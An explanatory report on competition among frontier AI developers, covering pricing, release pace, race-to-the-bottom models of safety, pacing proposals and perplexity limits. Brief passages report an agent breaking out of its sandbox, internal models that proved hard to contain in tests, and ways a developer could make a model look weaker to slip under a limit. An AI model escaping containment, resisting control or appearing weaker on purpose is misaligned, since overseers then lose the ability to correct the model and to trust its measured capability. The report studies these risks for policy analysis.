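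A cheap rival model can limit prices even if few customers switch to it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that DeepSeek-V2 lowered the price customers considered normal, because it cost far less than models in GPT-4's class. Customers who could credibly switch to the cheaper model can bargain for a discount without switching. These discounts are hard to measure because large customers negotiate them privately and OpenRouter's list prices don't include them.

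Companies more often respond with frequent point releases. After its first weeks on OpenRouter, a frontier model loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks. Newer models from rivals take about four-fifths of the share it loses in the first year. These losses are difficult to tie to particular launches, because a model's share falls by about 23% on average in the four weeks after a comparable rival appears and by about 21% in the rare four-week periods without one.

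Companies also take customers from their own older models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet brought in more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rivals would soon have taken many of those customers anyway, so Anthropic had little to gain by delaying the new model, although in theory a company should hesitate to replace such a dominant product. Anthropic earned more than any other company on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks, even though none of its models kept its share for long.

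### Specialising in coding or low cost

A company can also avoid direct competition by being better at one kind of work. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed in high demand on OpenRouter after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding benchmark (60.4% without its reasoning mode, compared with 72.9%). Fradkin suggests that customers may have valued something the benchmark missed, trusted the brand, or used coding tools that worked better with Claude. The comparison covers only a few weeks, and the version of Gemini on offer was free at first but had usage limits, which may have reduced demand for it.

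Specialising doesn't keep rivals away for long if the speciality is profitable. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue from businesses after its coding tool became popular, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*. OpenAI then pushed its own coding product, Codex, and closed much of the gap. Its Super Bowl advertisement in February 2026 promoted the Codex app instead of ChatGPT.

Coding is also where customers leave an old model fastest. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier model's share of programming work halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play halves in about seven months and its share of translation doesn't fall at all. Coding is the largest market on OpenRouter, at about half of the traffic it classifies, but a company that specialises in it has to keep releasing better models to hold its share. A model that is good enough for translation can earn money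 for much longer.

Developers of open-weight models often compete on price. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter from May to September 2025, in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23. The open-weight models reached about 90% of the closed models' performance, yet closed models processed about 80% of the tokens. For many customers, either the extra performance was worth paying for or switching was too much trouble. A large enough saving can outweigh both reasons to stay. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

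### Buyers keep their options open

Customers have adapted to the leading model changing every few months. In April 2026, several business leaders told Axios that their IT departments were avoiding long commitments to one model so that they could change providers. Technology executives at several Wall Street banks said they were focusing on giving employees a choice of models. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, had just made more of OpenAI's models available to its cloud customers.

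Software developers were doing much the same a year earlier. Fradkin found that popular coding and chat apps each used several models at once. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a new frontier model typically enters an app's ten most-used models one week after it appears on OpenRouter, but customers as a whole take about five and a half weeks to make half of the eventual switch.

Switching models takes work even when a company keeps several available. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites research showing that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which of two models does better. A company that has spent months adjusting its instructions and safety checks for one model may have to do much of that work again for another. Adaptations made for one version can also work less well after the developer updates the model.

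These costs determine who has a reason to wait for the next model. A developer on OpenRouter can switch by changing one line of code, so they have no reason to delay a project because a better model is due next month. A bank that needs months to approve a model has more reason to wait, but with a new leader every seven weeks or so, it would never buy anything if it always waited for the next one. A short contract lets the bank start now and reconsider later. Short contracts also make it easier for rivals to win the bank's business, which gives every AI company another reason to release its next model quickly.

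## Does competition over releases weaken safety work, and can companies slow it?

Competition gives companies a reason to spend less time on safety, and press reports describe testers at OpenAI who had days to do work that once took months. But companies have held back strong models even while rivals were close behind. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, and OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable models may become. Outside modelling suggests that the delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The two companies also disagree about how to measure a limit on capability.

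### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

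In the model, a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The importance of capability in the race is µ. When µ is large, capability decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little. When µ is close to zero, the teams differ only in the precautions they take, so they take none.

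Suppose there are two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowered its safety to 0.9, it would win about 55% of the time, but its AI would avoid disaster only 90% of the time, so its chance of winning safely would fall to about 49%. Neither team therefore cuts its safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

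Now suppose both teams know that their capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2. The weaker team can score up to 1.2 by taking no precautions, so the stronger one can't raise its safety level above 0.3 without risking a loss. It wins at that level, with a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the risk is 42%.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when µ = 2:

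| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more teams and more enmity between them raise the risk. More surprisingly, teams' knowledge of their own and their rivals' capabilities also raises it. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut its precautions.

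There are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when µ is high and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

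Public leaderboards show every AI company roughly how close its rivals are, which in this model is usually bad for safety. But they rank finished AI models, not how well a company can build the next one, so real companies fall somewhere between the last two columns. Buyers and governments also need the rankings, a benefit this model leaves out.

### How far the model fits AI companies

The model has one race with one winner, but an AI company that loses first place can win it back. It therefore has much less reason to gamble than a team in the model, unless it believes the next leader will automate AI research and stay ahead permanently. The leading companies now take that possibility seriously, so the model may fit the industry better than it did in 2013.

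The model understates the risk in one respect, because it includes only the winner's precautions. A company in third place can also lose control of an AI system or sell one that helps criminals.

The model also assumes that safety work only holds a team back in the race. Readers quoted on LessWrong's *ai arms race* page objected that teams may need some kinds of safety to build anything effective, and one suggested adding a government regulator. The objection holds for much everyday safety work, since a coding agent that ignores instructions is hard to sell. It is weaker for work on preventing rare disasters, which customers may not foresee. Armstrong and colleagues themselves call the model simplified, and suggest versions in which teams have uncertain information or dislike some rivals more than others.

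Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can also improve safety. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says the effect is stronger if Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

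*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mainly criticizes that concession. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic races towards superintelligence to set an example, other companies will copy the racing as well as the example. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards far too low. Someone who thinks those standards are nearly good enough could reasonably accept it.

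### Shorter tests and rival-release clauses

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date the day before Google's developer conference. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. They had six months for GPT-4, and one tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it was confident in its methods.

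Both accounts can be true. Automation speeds up tests for known dangers but helps less with the slow search for dangers nobody has thought of. OpenAI's release schedule also makes long tests difficult. Since GPT-5, it has released a flagship model about every 52 days, so testing each for six months would mean testing three or four models at once. The reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and they don't show that the shorter tests missed anything serious.

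Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on the ECI in March 2025, but Google didn't publish the model's first safety document until about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental.

Some companies' safety rules take competition into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must still be more protective than the other developer's.

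A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 policy similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival's actions already posed a serious risk to the world, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

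The argument for such clauses is that one company's safeguards prevent little harm if criminals can get the same ability elsewhere, while the objection is that they tie every company's standards to those of the least careful one. That resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which each team lowers its safety a little in response to the others. OpenAI's conditions should slow this decline, but OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met.

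### Models that companies held back

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 because the model was much better at hacking than earlier ones. This let the partners start fixing their software before attackers had a similar model. Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

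Anthropic probably gave up several weeks in first place by waiting. The simple race model predicts that a company with a close rival would rush instead. But the restriction also had some benefits for Anthropic, since the announcement advertised how strong the model was and Anthropic's partners could use it in the meantime.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI also paused work for safety reasons in September. It temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an agent broke out of its sandbox (a closed-off environment). OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". It had released GPT-6.1 Sol by 23 October, so the pause didn't delay its releases for long.

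Governments can force a delay. In June 2026, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's too, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

### Calls to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a joint statement from employees of frontier AI companies with 1,386 signatures, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but they don't ask for an immediate slowdown.

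In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Parekh writes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had unilaterally delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. He could extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

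Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that makes everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the pretraining delay slows Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose such a trick. Outside evaluators could give a better answer, since Anthropic plans to let them work inside the company with access like an employee's.

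### How six weeks become three days

To estimate what these steps would achieve, forecasters at the AI Futures Project simulate how AI development speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. They compare the dates at which AI reaches various milestones with and without each step. The results vary widely with the assumptions, so the forecasters report medians. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks the true effect is slightly larger.

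The number is so small because only pretraining stops. Researchers and existing models keep looking for better methods, which the delayed run can then use. A rough calculation, much simpler than the simulation, shows the effect. If the new model would make research 6% faster than the current one does, a 42-day delay would set research back by about two and a half days.

A waiting period has a larger effect if companies apply it to every new model, because the delays add up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the AI Futures Project's model for superintelligence, and Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones:

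| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one awaiting release. They point out that Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, far more than any figure in the table. The mathematician Olle Häggström was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and the new measures to slowing to 85.

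These estimates come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, so a figure like "126 days" is much too precise. The reasoning behind them is more solid. A delay that leaves research running can't set progress back by anything close to its full length, so Lifland thinks a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up, would do more than the six-week delay.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

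OpenAI wants companies to agree on limits that no model may cross until its developer has shown that its safeguards are good enough. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman present these limits as a way to keep people in control. The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

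Perplexity is another way to express training loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For each token in a test text, evaluators take the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = average of −ln(p)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 50% and 25%. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04, and the perplexity, which is lower for better models, is 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.8 equally likely tokens.

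OpenAI's figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on unpublished data from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2). OpenAI would have taken 11 months to cross that range at the old rate but needs about seven weeks at the new one, so a limit set at slightly the wrong point would soon be useless.

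The weakness of a limit based on perplexity is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to the end of 2025.

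Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If that also held for the leading closed models, a perplexity limit would at best slow progress from 15 ECI points a year to about eight. Progress might be faster than that, since companies would have a strong incentive to move their money into post-training.

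In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's curve in return for OpenAI's. But Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would ignore much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

### Who could check a limit?

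An agreement does little if a company can break it unnoticed, and whether others would notice depends on what the agreement measures. Perplexity is calculated from the average loss per token, and companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 70. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 125, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. If the agreement barred losses below 0.68 per token, only the second company would be in breach. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic would be in the second company's position because it uses more tokens per word than OpenAI.

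Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies also test on different data, so only the shapes of their published curves are comparable. A proper check would need a shared text that no company had trained on, and access to the raw base models, which the leading companies don't normally sell.

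A perplexity limit would also give companies a reason to make their models look weak, whereas on benchmarks they try to make them look strong. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text worse but could still be extremely capable. They think a perplexity limit would be useful, but less so than other ways of slowing down.

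The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. It is probably easier to check because inspectors can count chips. However, companies keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap would slow them less over time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Nobody outside the company can see these, so Anthropic wants independent evaluators inside it to verify them. Perplexity would need inspectors too. Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't name any inspectors or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

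### Should one company slow down alone?

The argument against slowing down is that rivals will use the time to get ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 about a week after its release, so a company that delays by six weeks may lose its lead. Amodei himself calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

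A reader of StanislavKrym's post illustrated the argument with hypothetical numbers. In the example, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly and 60% if somebody else does. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the chance falls by 20 percentage points.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changes. If stopping could lead to an agreement to slow down, and things go well 95% of the time under such an agreement, then stopping is the better bet when it has more than a 57% chance of producing the agreement. If the careful company would succeed only 70% of the time, that threshold falls to 29%. The dispute is therefore largely about how much safer the careful company is and whether anyone would follow its example.

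Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so no American slowdown can be enough without an international deal. A pause would gain time and show China that the US is serious. If negotiations failed, he would have companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

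So far, companies have mostly matched each other's easier steps. Rival executives endorsed Amodei's September essay within a day, and Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI did. Publishing a curve gives competitors some information, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than postponing a model. These exchanges are encouraging for a future agreement on what to measure, but they provide little evidence of whether a company would give up months of progress because a rival had.

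A six-week delay also risks much less than stopping altogether, so it can be worthwhile with less than a 57% chance of producing an agreement. Even if no rival delays its own release, Anthropic gets six more weeks to secure the model's weights.

### What unreleased models do to the rankings

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the internal models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that their company could safely release its strongest models. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping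 a model internal doesn't make it safe.

Public rankings can't include models that outsiders can't test. If two equally strong companies each finish a model on the same day and one holds its model back for two months, the other will appear to be about 2.5 ECI points ahead at the current rate of progress. The more careful company could lose customers because it looks weaker, and face more pressure to release.

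Withholding also distorts how long leads seem to last. If every company holds back its best model, the public leader may stay first for months while the real frontier advances. If one company then releases a model it has had for half a year, the ranking will show a sudden leap that happened six months earlier. The published loss curves partly show the withheld progress, since both companies included internal models. OpenAI's newest internal model has a clearly lower loss than GPT-6.2, but without its post-training, outsiders can't work out what it would score on the ECI.
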